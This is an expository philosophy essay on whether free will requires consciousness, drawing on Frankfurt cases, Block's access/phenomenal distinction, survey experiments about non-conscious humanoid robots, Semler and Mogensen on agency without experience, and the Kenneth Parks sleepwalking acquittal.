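# Free Will and Consciousness: Whether One Requires the Other, and Whether Denying Either Defeats Itself

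## What free will and consciousness mean, and how one could depend on the other

Most philosophers now use "free will" to mean the control over one's conduct that a person would need to be morally responsible for it. Consciousness, in its central sense, is experience, such as the taste of coffee, a toothache or the sound of rain. Philosophers have long suspected that the two depend on each other, which raises three questions. Could a being that experiences nothing have free will? Could a being without free will, or without any power to act, be conscious? Does a person who denies that anyone is free, or that anyone is conscious, undercut the denial by making it?

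Everyday judgements conflict over whether acting freely requires awareness. In *The Role of Consciousness in Free Action*, Woodward imagines a person with a long history of sleepwalking who is filmed taking cake from the refrigerator at night. Most people would say that the sleepwalker did not eat the cake freely, and would give their lack of awareness as the reason. But when a basketball player spots an open teammate out of the corner of her eye and passes without thinking, processes she is unaware of shape her action too, and it is much harder to say that she did not pass freely. Woodward attributes the difficulty to unsettled questions about what consciousness does in the mind and what freedom requires.

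### Free will and agency

The definition of free will involves a demanding kind of responsibility that philosophers call basic desert. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who is responsible in this sense deserves praise or blame regardless of the good or harm that would result from giving it. A judge who sends a thief to prison because the thief deserves it supposes that the thief had free will, while a judge who does so only to deter other thieves need not.

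The two main ideas of this control are leeway, the ability to do otherwise, and sourcehood, being the source of one's own conduct. Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true, have explained sourcehood as acting either from a process that responds to reasons or from desires and values that one identifies with. Luke, for example, has agoraphobia, which gives him an irresistible desire to stay indoors. When he stays in, he does what he most wants to do. But he would stay in no matter what reason he had to go out, and he may wish he didn't have the desire, so he is not the source of his staying in on either account.

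A person may be the source of a decision without having leeway. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised a type of case to show that people can be responsible without leeway, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Free Will* (2002) discusses a later version by John Martin Fischer. A neurosurgeon, Black, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him decide to vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides for Clinton on his own, and the device never steps in. He could not have decided otherwise, but the decision seems to be his own, and he seems responsible for it.

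Critics answer with a dilemma about the inclination that the device monitors. If the absence of that inclination guarantees that Jones will decide for Clinton, then something settled his decision before he made it, and anyone who thinks this rules out responsibility will not grant that Jones is responsible. If its absence does not guarantee this, Jones might still have decided for Bush, so he has kept his leeway. Philosophers have since built versions of the case to escape the dilemma, but they still disagree about whether any succeeds.

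Most of the traditional debate over free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix a single possible future. Nobody can change the past or the laws, so if our acts follow from the two together, they seem not to be up to us. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes, an early compatibilist, thought that impediments take away liberty and that a cause as such is not an impediment. Libertarians (the name is unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that free will exists and requires that determinism be false. Free will sceptics hold that no one has free will. Hard determinists are sceptics because they think determinism is true and excludes free will. Many other sceptics take no stand on determinism and argue that we would lack the control that free will requires either way.

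Woodward notes that how consciousness bears on freedom is largely separate from this dispute. It depends more on what it takes to control an act, to do it for a reason, or to express one's own values in it, and both compatibilists and libertarians need some account of these.

Agency is the capacity to act, and it is weaker than free will. An essay on animals in The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates the difference with a dog. When someone throws a stick, the dog can run after it or stop to urinate, and which it does depends on the dog. The dog therefore acts, whereas copper sulphate does not, because it cannot hold back from dissolving when put in water under the right conditions. But the essay holds that the dog probably lacks full-blown free will, which people associate with choosing one's values and the sort of person one wants to be. The same gap exists in humans. Toddlers act, as Semler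 (2025) observes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, but they are not moral agents, because they do not yet have moral concepts.

Philosophers disagree about how simple a creature can be and still count as an agent. The essay on animals reserves the term "agent" for beings that could either do a thing or refrain from it in exactly the same situation, and argues that even a dog's power to do this is hard to reconcile with determinism. On the more usual conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, an agent need only act intentionally, which normally means acting for a reason. Some theorists count even bacteria as agents, because a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings to sustain itself.

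People also act in thought. Working out a sum in one's head is a mental action, whereas a tune that comes to mind unbidden just occurs. But some philosophers have concluded that thoughts are hardly ever actions. They argue that doing something intentionally means intending it first, so thinking a thought intentionally would absurdly require intending that very thought before having it. Alfred Mele replies that a more modest intention is enough. Someone making up their mind about a job offer begins with the intention to settle the question, rather than to decide to accept, and this makes the deciding something they do.

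### Experience, access and being awake

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, argued that the word "consciousness" covers several different things, and distinguished two of them. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Block thought this could not be defined without circularity, only conveyed through synonyms and examples such as pains, smells and the look of things. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. Speech matters least of the three, because Block wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

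Two of Block's examples show how phenomenal and access consciousness might occur separately. In the first, you are deep in conversation, and at noon you suddenly realise that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along, but it became available for you to think about and act on only at noon. The second starts from blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some reliably guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagines a patient who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is a horizontal line simply pops into his head, with no visual experience of it. The information his visual system picks up would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Block knew of no such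 patient and offered the case only as conceivable.

Scientists and philosophers still argue over the distinction between access and phenomenality. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, proposed treating them as two conditions that a state must meet together to be conscious. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that this would settle by definition whether experience can occur without access, a question that research has yet to answer. The reply seems right, at least as a point about method, because people who suspect that there is experience without access need a word for it, even if they turn out to be wrong.

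The claim that free will needs consciousness can be close to a truism if it refers to access consciousness, but highly contentious if it refers to phenomenal consciousness, or experience. Semler takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness, since a being that could not use its information in reasoning could hardly act for moral reasons, but argues at length that such an agent does not need phenomenal consciousness.

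Being awake is different from having experiences. John Searle, whom Block quotes, defines consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when we wake and continue until we fall into a dreamless sleep, fall into a coma or die. He needs the word "dreamless" because someone dreaming of falling off a cliff is asleep but still having an experience. Some philosophers have argued that staying awake involves mental action. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that having experiences involves mental action, because dreamers have experiences without being awake.

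### Four ways of needing something

A claim that one thing needs another can be of very different strengths.

The weakest kind of dependence is causal. *Agency* gives an example from feminist philosophy, where writers stress how much people depend on others for their autonomy, the ability to run their own lives. Read causally, this means that a person would not acquire or keep the ability without upbringing and support from other people. But the ability, once acquired, could still be a fact about that person alone, and something else could in principle have produced it.

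One may also need the other because of how human minds happen to be built. The second is then part of the mechanism by which humans have the first, rather than just something that helps cause it, though a creature built differently might have the first by other means.

A constitutive link is stronger than either. Colour depends on extension in this way. Anything red is red over some area, and this would be true however the world was arranged, even though extension does not cause the red. The philosopher Andrea Westlund makes an equally strong claim about autonomy. She holds that being autonomous consists partly in being responsive to others in a kind of dialogue, so nothing could make a person autonomous without that relation to others.

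The strongest link holds by definition. Anyone who denies that a widow has been married has not understood the word "widow". The link between colour and extension is not definitional, since someone can understand "red" without thinking of area.

Block has an example, made for a different purpose, that shows how one claim can hold in one of these ways and fail in another. In a computer that works by running water through pipes and valves, computing needs water, and it stops if the pipes are drained. But an electrical computer could go through exactly the same operations without water, so water is not constitutive of computing. Block also warns that the possibility of the dry machine does not show that the water in the wet one does nothing.

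Much of the debate becomes clearer if experience takes the place of water and free action takes the place of computing. Researchers have proposed that consciousness has many functions that matter to free action, including learning complex new behaviour and planning several steps ahead. Woodward grants that humans may rely on consciousness whenever they act freely, but points out that this could be an accident of our evolution. Experiments on people can show what human minds need, but they cannot by themselves show what any free being would need, so philosophers use imagined cases to investigate that.

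If someone can describe a free being without experience and not contradict themselves, that refutes the claim that free will needs consciousness by definition, but it does not by itself refute the constitutive claim. The phrase "a red thing with no extension" contains no contradiction, yet no such thing could exist. So anyone who relies on an imagined case also has to argue that it is possible.

If free will requires consciousness, it is also ambiguous when the consciousness must be present. Most drivers are not aware of signalling when they turn, yet they signal for a reason, and the law holds them responsible if they fail to. Such an act may be free because conscious effort once went into forming the habit, or because the driver could consciously step in if something went wrong. Both proposals concern how beings that are already conscious exercise freedom. Whether a being that has never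 had any experience could have the capacity for freedom is a further question, as Semler stresses for moral agency.

### Which needs which

The claim that free will needs consciousness is independent of the claim that consciousness needs free will. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for example by thinking that only a creature with feelings could deserve blame, but that a newborn baby has feelings and no free will. The first claim is false if there is a possible being that is free and feels nothing, and the second is false if there is a possible being that feels and is not free.

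A free will sceptic can accept that free will requires consciousness. But a sceptic who also accepted that consciousness requires free will would have to conclude that nobody has ever felt anything, which most sceptics don't want to claim. Partly for this reason, the more plausible view is that consciousness requires agency, which is a weaker requirement than free will. A conscious being that could not act at all, even in thought, would be a counterexample both to this view and to the view that consciousness requires free will, since whatever has free will can act. A conscious being that acts without being free, as the dog may be, would be a counterexample only to the view that consciousness requires free will.

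### Claims and beliefs that undercut themselves

Judging whether a denial of free will or consciousness undercuts itself requires separating two faults that often share a name. A claim is self-refuting, as Chevarie-Cossette explains in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (2019), when it contradicts itself because it applies to itself. "No universal proposition is true" is an example, because it is a universal proposition. Self-defeat is a fault in believing something, and it comes in two kinds, which Chevarie-Cossette illustrates with Tommy, a philosophy student drawn to radical theses.

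If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, his believing it makes it false, even though the claim is not contradictory and might be true of a stone. If he comes to believe that he will not acquire a single justified belief that day, his believing it does not make it false, and he may be right. But if he is right, this belief is not justified either, because he acquired it that day.

It matters which kind of self-defeat a critic has found. If denying consciousness were like believing that one has no beliefs, the denial would be false. If denying free will were like Tommy's belief about his day, the critic would have shown only that nobody can reasonably deny free will, and it might still be true that no one is free. Chevarie-Cossette thinks we should give up a belief once we recognise it as self-defeating, since such beliefs are typically either false or unsupported by reasons. This advice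 about what to believe does not prove that the opposite is true.

Whether a belief defeats itself can also depend on the believer's reasons for holding it. Suppose Tommy believes he is hopeless at remembering the distant past because he remembers forgetting his best friend's name four times when he was eight. If his belief is true, he shouldn't trust that memory. He could have held the same belief without this problem if he had relied on his mother's word instead. Similarly, a person who denies free will because human beings lack leeway might defeat their own position, while someone who denies it for a different reason does not.

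## A robot that behaves like a person but feels nothing

Imagine that engineers learn to build humanoid robots with computers for brains. The robots look, talk and act like people, and you would need an X-ray to tell the difference. When one of them slams its hand in a car door, it yells and guards the hand until someone repairs it. But none of these robots has ever felt pain or anything else. If one of them stole your wallet, would it have acted freely, and would it deserve blame?

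The robot has access consciousness and lacks only phenomenal consciousness, so the case separates experience from the abilities it might give a person. If the robot could have free will, then experience is not a necessary part of free will, even if humans rely on it. If it could not, despite having all our abilities, then experience must contribute something to freedom besides abilities.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall note in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* that compatibilists, libertarians and free will sceptics have all asserted that free will requires consciousness, but few have explained why. Those who do usually point to an ability, such as deliberation, that free will requires and that consciousness supports in humans. A robot that deliberated without experience would show that deliberation depends on consciousness only in minds built like ours. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that responsibility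 requires awareness of what gives an act its moral significance, but he means access consciousness, which the robot has.

### What people say about such robots

In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) had 179 adults, recruited through an online work platform, read about a humanoid machine called Sal, who notices that a man leaving a coffee shop has forgotten his wallet. In some versions Sal steals the wallet, and in others he gives it back. Shepherd also varied whether the machines were conscious. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, have emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that they behave just like human beings but do none of these things.

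Participants then rated how much they agreed that Sal acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 (least agreement) to 6 (most). The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious one, and it made no difference whether he stole the wallet or returned it. Answers about whether Sal was in control, made a decision, was morally responsible and deserved blame or praise followed the same pattern.

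Part of this gap may come from the wording rather than the lack of feeling. The text about the non-conscious machines also said that they do not consciously deliberate, which a reader could easily take to mean that Sal never weighed up what to do. That would be a reason to doubt Sal's freedom even if experience itself were irrelevant.

Two further experiments by Shepherd concern a man, Jim, who punches an acquaintance, Larry, in a bar. In the first, Jim has no conscious vision on his right side, though his brain still processes what is there, as in blindsight. The average free will ratings were above 5 when Larry stood where Jim could consciously see him and about 4.2 when he stood on the blind side. Whether Jim was a proud brawler or a committed pacifist made no significant difference. In the second, Jim's left hand acts outside his conscious control. When that hand threw the punch, the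 ratings fell to 2.91 for the brawler and 2.14 for the pacifist, but participants still tended to say that the brawler was responsible and deserved blame. Jim is conscious throughout, so these results bear on the robot only indirectly. They suggest that consciousness affects people's judgements of freedom more than an agent's character does.

Nahmias and colleagues tried to find out which features of consciousness people link to free will. In their first study, 324 undergraduates read either about humanoid robots or about humans who did the same things, such as freeing a dog's paw from a grate or hesitating between two breakfast cereals. Some read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had supplied all their knowledge in advance. Participants were not told whether the robots were conscious. They credited the robots with less free will and responsibility than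 the humans, and also with less emotion, sensation, reasoning and understanding of others. Whether the robots learned or were programmed made no detectable difference. Participants who thought the robots were conscious credited them with more of all these traits, including free will, but this is a correlation, so it does not show that one opinion caused the other.

The second study randomly assigned 278 undergraduates to read either that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, or that they only appear to. The researchers again varied whether the robots learned or came preprogrammed, and this again had no effect. Participants attributed more free will to the conscious robots, but the result only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance (F(1, 274) = 3.89, p = .05). If the description had no influence, a difference at least this large would arise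 by chance about one time in twenty. The description accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the variation in the free will scores, compared with 34 per cent in Shepherd's study. Among other differences between the studies, the later text did not deny that the robots deliberate, and participants rated the conscious and non-conscious robots about equally good at reasoning. This suggests that some of Shepherd's large effect came from the remark about deliberation.

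Nahmias and colleagues also found no effect on judgements of moral responsibility when they described the robot as conscious. That is awkward for anyone who defines free will as the control that responsibility requires, because if people used the term that way, their judgements of free will and responsibility should change together. Either the small effect on free will was due to chance, or ordinary people mean something by "free will" that is less closely tied to blame.

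The clearest finding in the second study was that the emotion participants attributed to the robots statistically accounted for almost all of the effect of describing them as conscious. The conscious description raised the free will score by 0.31. Nahmias and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. With attributed emotion held constant, the remaining effect was 0.003. Both basic emotions, such as fear and sadness, and social ones, such as guilt and pride, predicted attributed free will. Sensations, such as experiencing the smell of food, did not. But the researchers randomly assigned only the descriptions, so attributions of free will could have influenced attributions of emotion instead. For example, participants already inclined to see the robots as free might have credited them with guilt for that reason.

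Separate evidence suggests that people's judgements about agency affect their judgements about consciousness. In *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) described a humanoid machine whose behaviour and thought were either deterministic, so that the same inputs would always produce the same behaviour, or indeterministic. They asked participants how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the machine probably had a conscious mental life. In the first study, average agreement was 2.54 for the deterministic machine and 4.17 for the indeterministic one. The averages were 2.71 and 3.98 in a second study, which dropped any mention of conscious decisions from the question. The gap was smaller in a third study, with averages of 3.08 and 3.71.

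People do not always see less consciousness where they see less freedom. Björnsson and Shepherd also described machines whose makers could predict and steer them, and participants in the third study attributed less free will to these machines than to unpredictable ones (2.91 against 3.90) but no less consciousness. Statistical modelling suggested that determinism affected judgements of consciousness through judgements about free will, choice, responsibility or knowledge of right and wrong, but could not show which. Björnsson and Shepherd suggest that people associate both freedom and consciousness with being an agent, so doubting one leads them to doubt the other. This fits earlier work by Adam Arico and colleagues, who found that people asked to answer quickly took longer to deny feelings to insects than to vehicles.

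### What surveys can show about the concept

Philosophers often defend theories of free will by appeal to common intuitions, so it matters what those intuitions are. Shepherd concludes that philosophers should either explain the link people see between consciousness and free will or justify giving it up. But a survey is a poor way to show how strong that link is. If free will required consciousness by definition, nobody who understood the words would say that the non-conscious Sal acted freely. The spread of the ratings implies that many participants did say so, which counts against a link by definition, at least in ordinary usage, but leaves weaker links open.

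Surveys also can't easily show whether people see consciousness as part of what makes someone responsible or only expect the two to occur together. Everyone we have met who seemed responsible for their acts also seemed conscious, so people may expect the same of a robot.

Participants may also fail to imagine what the researcher describes. In the blind-side experiment, 40 of the 99 people who read that Jim had no conscious awareness of Larry still said that Jim was aware of punching him. Only 68 of the 94 people who read about the non-conscious Sal agreed that it made sense to suppose that something without consciousness behaves just like a human being. Björnsson and Shepherd tentatively explain this by suggesting that we automatically take an agent to be conscious. Imagining one that is not would mean overriding that default, which would feel strange even though we can find no contradiction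 in it. They leave open whether the default reveals something about the nature of agency or is only a habit of human minds.

### The argument that nothing would matter to the robot

Nahmias and colleagues give a reason to think the common intuition is correct. They propose that an agent can have free will only if things can matter to it, which requires that it can feel good or bad about how its choices turn out, for instance disappointed when they damage something it cares about. A robot without experience could not have such feelings. It might evaluate its options and reason in complex ways, but nothing would matter to it, so it would lack free will.

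They draw support from two accounts of responsibility. Peter Strawson argued in 1962 that responsibility is grounded in the emotions we feel in response to one another's good or ill will, such as gratitude, resentment and guilt. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, holds that people are responsible only for acts that express their "deep self", the things they care about. Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his craving for a drug and loses every struggle against it. Theories like Sripada's can explain why the addict does not seem responsible for taking the drug, because the craving is his strongest desire but opposes everything he cares about.

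Strawson's account supports the first step, that things must matter to a free agent, less directly than it may seem to, because being a fitting target of resentment does not obviously require being able to feel it. Nahmias and colleagues could reply that blame calls for guilt, so it is out of place if the wrongdoer cannot feel guilty. Semler similarly grants that there is no point in praising a robot if the purpose of praise is to make the recipient happy. But Semler argues that a robot that helped a stranger because it was the right thing to do would still be praiseworthy.

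This seems right if free will is the control required for basic desert, which does not depend on the effects of praise or blame. It is less convincing if deserving blame means deserving to feel bad, because a robot that cannot feel bad could not deserve blame. Much of the disagreement about the robot may therefore depend on what a blameworthy person deserves.

The second step, from mattering to feeling, depends on what caring is. Sripada defines cares by a four-part role in a person's psychology. First, a care motivates a person to pursue something for its own sake. Katya wants to catch a bus to get to class, and to get to class to become a doctor, but she wants to relieve suffering for its own sake. Second, someone who cares about a thing wants to go on caring about it, and would not be indifferent to a pill that erased the care. Third, she tends to judge the thing good, and fourth, she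 tends to respond emotionally to how it fares.

A robot could apparently have the first three without any experience. It could pursue the relief of suffering for its own sake, resist attempts to reprogram that goal and judge the goal worthwhile. The emotional part is harder to have without experience. Nahmias and colleagues quote Sripada's example of Paul, who cares about children in Sudan and is liable to sadness and despair when things go badly for them. They find it difficult to imagine a creature with no experience at all responding this way.

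Some philosophers and psychologists argue that emotions need not be felt, and Mogensen (2024) reviews their case in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces changed how much of a lemon-lime drink participants poured and drank, but not the mood they reported. On Jesse Prinz's theory, an emotion registers changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and thereby tracks something important to the person, such as danger or loss. Neither registering bodily changes nor tracking what is important appears to require conscious experience.

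Mogensen acknowledges that the evidence for unfelt emotion is modest. Participants in the drink experiments may have had a slight feeling that they did not notice, and they were conscious in any case. So the experiments do not show that a being without any experience could have emotions.

Mogensen also discusses a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. On a distant planet, non-conscious robots make art, form friendships and raise families. You are about to cut open a small one when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. Kagan thinks it would plainly be wrong to continue, because the robots are agents. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but because the robots seem to have emotions. Corporations arguably also have preferences and act on them, yet breaking one up does not trouble us in the same way. The robot case therefore supports the idea that things could go well or badly for a being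 with unfelt emotions. But Mogensen warns against relying on it heavily, because it is hard to picture a desperate mother without picturing her as feeling desperate.

Nahmias and colleagues could insist that an outcome matters to an agent only if the agent feels something about it. This would secure the second step of their argument, but the first step would still need further support. Sripada's theory gives a reason to think that a responsible agent's acts must express its deepest commitments. If unfelt cares could guide a robot's choices just as felt cares guide ours, it is unclear why the feeling should make our choices freer. Kammerer (2024) similarly argues in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that conscious states probably have no distinctive role in grounding value compared with their closest non-conscious counterparts. The surveys cannot settle the question, because Nahmias and colleagues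 asked in their second study about non-conscious robots that only appear to experience emotions, not about robots that have real emotions but do not feel them.

### Acting for reasons without feeling

The opposing view is that freedom depends on what an agent can do with reasons. Daniel Dennett, in a 1984 passage that Nahmias and colleagues quote, discussed imagined creatures that are not conscious but can evaluate themselves rationally and react appropriately when we give them reasons. He asked, "Isn't that what freedom hinges upon, whether or not it amounts to consciousness?"

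Semler develops this idea in detail for moral agency. Semler defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. Suppose a team of engineers and philosophers sets out to build one but cannot give it experience. Semler argues that the team could still give it the four abilities that moral agency plausibly requires, which are acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them.

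To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn, for example, packs her passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she need not crave it. Semler concludes that beliefs and desires function by combining to produce action, so a being without experience could have them.

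Moral concepts may seem to require more, since someone who has never felt pain might not really grasp what pain is. Semler replies that we also have a concept of pain that we apply to others without feeling what they feel. A robot could know that creatures in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes behaviour. That would be enough for it to recognise its obligations, even without knowing what pain is like.

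The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that to respond to a moral reason, an agent must "feel the pull" of it as well as register it. Semler accepts that people often feel this pull and that it helps them act well and quickly. But people also make moral decisions by calm reasoning, and sometimes have to act against the stronger feeling. On Semler's account, a robot responds to moral reasons if it notices the morally relevant facts, counts them for or against an action, and would decide differently if they were different.

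Véliz also argues that a moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are like to understand why harming others is wrong. Semler answers that this understanding depends less on our own experience than we suppose. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like, and people who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is one. This reply is weaker than the others, because all the people in these examples have felt something and may be extending a basic acquaintance with pain that the robot lacks. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but maintains that the other side still has to explain why a little experience makes so great a difference.

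Véliz also holds that a being without feelings could not care about morality, and so could not act for moral reasons. Semler replies that the robot could want others to be well off, and might even be less selfish than we are, since satisfying its own desires would bring it no pleasure. Semler does not expect to persuade people who hold emotion-centred theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's. The argument that the robot could be responsible is therefore most persuasive to those who think that responsibility depends on the capacity to recognise and act on reasons.

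In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) reaches a related conclusion about autonomy, the capacity for self-government that makes a person's thoughts and actions their own. This is close to what philosophers of free will call sourcehood. Mogensen describes an agent called Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what she has reason to do, her judgements about value are coherent and reasonably accurate, and she acts on them. She is also good at learning facts about her situation, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen takes these conditions to be enough for autonomy, and none of them is about emotions, moods or pains.

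One might object that without feelings Artemis would have no real reason to do anything. Mogensen considers Warren Quinn's case of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it and sees no good in it. His disposition may cause his behavior but doesn't make it intelligible. Some philosophers think he lacks a felt desire, while Quinn thinks he lacks the thought that turning on radios is good in some way. Mogensen thinks either would make his behavior intelligible, and since Artemis judges some things to be good, she can act intelligibly without feeling anything about them.

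If this is right, it undermines the claim that free agents must be able to care in an emotional sense. It does not show that they could lack experience altogether, because Artemis might have no emotions and still see colours and hear sounds. David Chalmers has imagined beings like this and called them Vulcans. Mogensen is more cautious about whether an autonomous agent could have no experience of any kind.

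### Whether self-government already requires experience

Mogensen describes several views on which an agent like Artemis would have to be conscious. On global workspace theories, the mind consists of many specialised systems working in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a central store that makes it available to all of them. An agent may need such a store to consider all its reasons when making a decision. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents that state in the right way. Autonomy may require this too, because people who ask whether a desire is worth acting on must be aware of having it.

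If one of these theories is true and autonomy requires the structure it describes, the non-conscious robot is impossible. Any machine able to govern itself as we do would have experiences because of that structure. The description of the robot would still contain no contradiction, so we could discover that it was impossible only through the science of consciousness. This would be a constitutive link between free will and consciousness, but it would not involve emotion or mattering.

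Mogensen raises doubts about both routes. An autonomous agent needs a unified point of view, but perhaps not one assembled from separate specialised systems. Autonomy may also involve a different kind of self-awareness from the kind that produces consciousness. For example, autonomy might require thoughts about one's desires, while consciousness depends on something more like an inner sense.

Some philosophers who do not explain consciousness by how the mind is organised hold that thoughts are about the world only because of their connection with experience. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland would then count as a belief partly because she can bring it to mind consciously, and the robot would have no beliefs. This would undercut Semler's argument at its first stage. The usual objection is that cognitive science explains much of what the mind does using representations that have no such connection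 with consciousness.

The view Mogensen finds most promising concerns rational belief. When you see a garden covered in snow, your belief that it has snowed seems to be justified partly by how the garden looks to you. A patient with blindsight who correctly guesses that an object is present does not seem justified in believing it is there. If all perceptual beliefs need experience to justify them, the robot's beliefs about the world would be unjustified, and an agent that could not form justified beliefs could hardly govern itself rationally.

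On a rival theory of justification, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and the robot's cameras and computers could be very reliable. Mogensen suggests that the two theories may be about different things, one about whether a person is rational in believing something and the other about whether the belief itself is in good order, and that autonomy depends on the person's rationality. But it is doubtful that the control required for responsibility depends on this kind of rationality. If Sal's sensors reliably tell him whose wallet is on the table, and he understands why taking it would be wrong, it is hard to see how an experience of the wallet would give him more control over whether he steals it.

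## A killing during sleep and Libet's finger movements

Unlike the robot, people feel things, but not everything they do comes from their consciousness. They sometimes act in their sleep or under influences they don't notice. If a common interpretation of Libet's experiments is right, their brains also start their movements before they are aware of intending to move. If an act is free only when it comes from consciousness, none of these acts is free, and ordinary life may contain far fewer free acts than we suppose.

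### The acquittal of Kenneth Parks

In the early hours of 24 May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, where he killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. One of his lawyers, Edwardh (2004), writes in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism* that Parks had fallen asleep on the couch while watching television. Several hours later he got up, put on his shoes and jacket and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. After the attack he drove to a police station and told the officers that he had killed two people and that it was all his fault.

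According to the judgments in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992), Parks had gambled on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. But he got on very well with his mother-in-law, who called him the "gentle giant", and he was due to have supper with his in-laws that same day to talk over his problems. Several of his relatives had sleep disorders. Five physicians testified for the defence that he had been sleepwalking. They told the jury that a sleepwalker cannot carry out a plan made while awake, understand what he is doing or stop himself. One explained that in deep sleep the cortex, which controls thinking and voluntary movement, is effectively in a coma, while older and deeper parts of the brain can still move the body and respond to stimuli. The prosecution had experts in the courtroom but did not call them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the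 judge acquitted him of attempted murder.

The prosecution appealed, arguing that sleepwalking is a "disease of the mind", which would have meant a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. The Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the acquittal. Three of the judges reasoned that the criminal law should punish only people who act voluntarily, and that someone in Parks's condition does not. The year before, the English Court of Appeal had classed sleepwalking as a disease of the mind in a case with different medical evidence. The defendant in that case, who had hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder, was not convicted either.

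The experts said both that Parks was unaware of what he was doing and that he could not have stopped, so the acquittal does not show which of these excused him. Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the Chief Justice hardly discussed what Parks had done. Parks drove across a busy highway to one particular house, and Grant and Spitz ask what directed him there if his mind did not.

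### Levy's case for awareness

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy defends what he calls the consciousness thesis, that responsibility requires awareness of what gives an act its moral significance. For Parks, as Caruso (2015) explains in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, the relevant facts would include that he was stabbing an innocent person. Levy counts people as aware of something if they can easily call it to mind for use in reasoning, without leading questions, and if it is guiding what they do. The facts that matter are the facts as the agent sees them, so a thief who takes a bag he believes belongs to a poor widow can deserve blame even if she is rich and had thrown the bag away.

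Levy intends this only as a necessary condition. He thinks luck prevents anyone from ever being responsible for anything, but he regards the role of consciousness as a separate question.

Levy's argument for the thesis relies on the global workspace theory. On this theory, conscious information is available throughout the mind, so a person can check a conscious thought against everything else they believe and value. Unconscious information reaches fewer systems, so the behaviour it guides is rigid. Levy argues that this matters on either of two popular accounts of responsibility. If responsible acts are those that express who the agent is, the attack did not express who Parks was, because the information that he was stabbing someone was never checked against his concerns and commitments. If responsible acts are those that the agent controls, in the sense that the process behind them responds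 to reasons in a regular and understandable way, Parks lacked control because the process could not respond to reasons such as his victim's pleas.

To explain how someone so unresponsive could drive a car, Levy suggests that practised skills leave behind "action scripts", chains of movements in which each triggers the next, as in changing gear. People need consciousness to learn a script but not to run it. A script responds to some cues, such as the layout of the streets, and ignores the rest. In another case, a woman who had taken a sleeping drug got out of bed, logged on to her email and sent three messages in six minutes inviting friends to dinner and drinks, and she remembered none of it.

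This explains the drive better than the attack. Parks must have driven to his in-laws' house many times, but nothing suggests that he had ever practised stabbing anyone. Levy could reply that the origin of the movements doesn't matter, provided that most of Parks's reasons could not influence the process producing them. But that reply only partly answers Grant and Spitz's question about the choice of victims.

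The thesis also applies to people who are awake. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to compare a man and a woman as candidates for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. When the man was streetwise, participants rated street experience as the more important qualification, and when he was well educated, they rated education as more important. They were aware of the criterion they gave but not of the preference for a man that had produced it. Levy concludes that they are not directly responsible for the sexism of their choice, because they never had the chance to compare that sexism with their values.

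Levy thinks people can be responsible for what they do even when something they haven't noticed influences them. In one experiment, trainee priests on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Ten per cent of those the researchers had told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who had plenty of time. The hurried students may not have realised how much being late affected them, but they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, so on Levy's view they can still be responsible.

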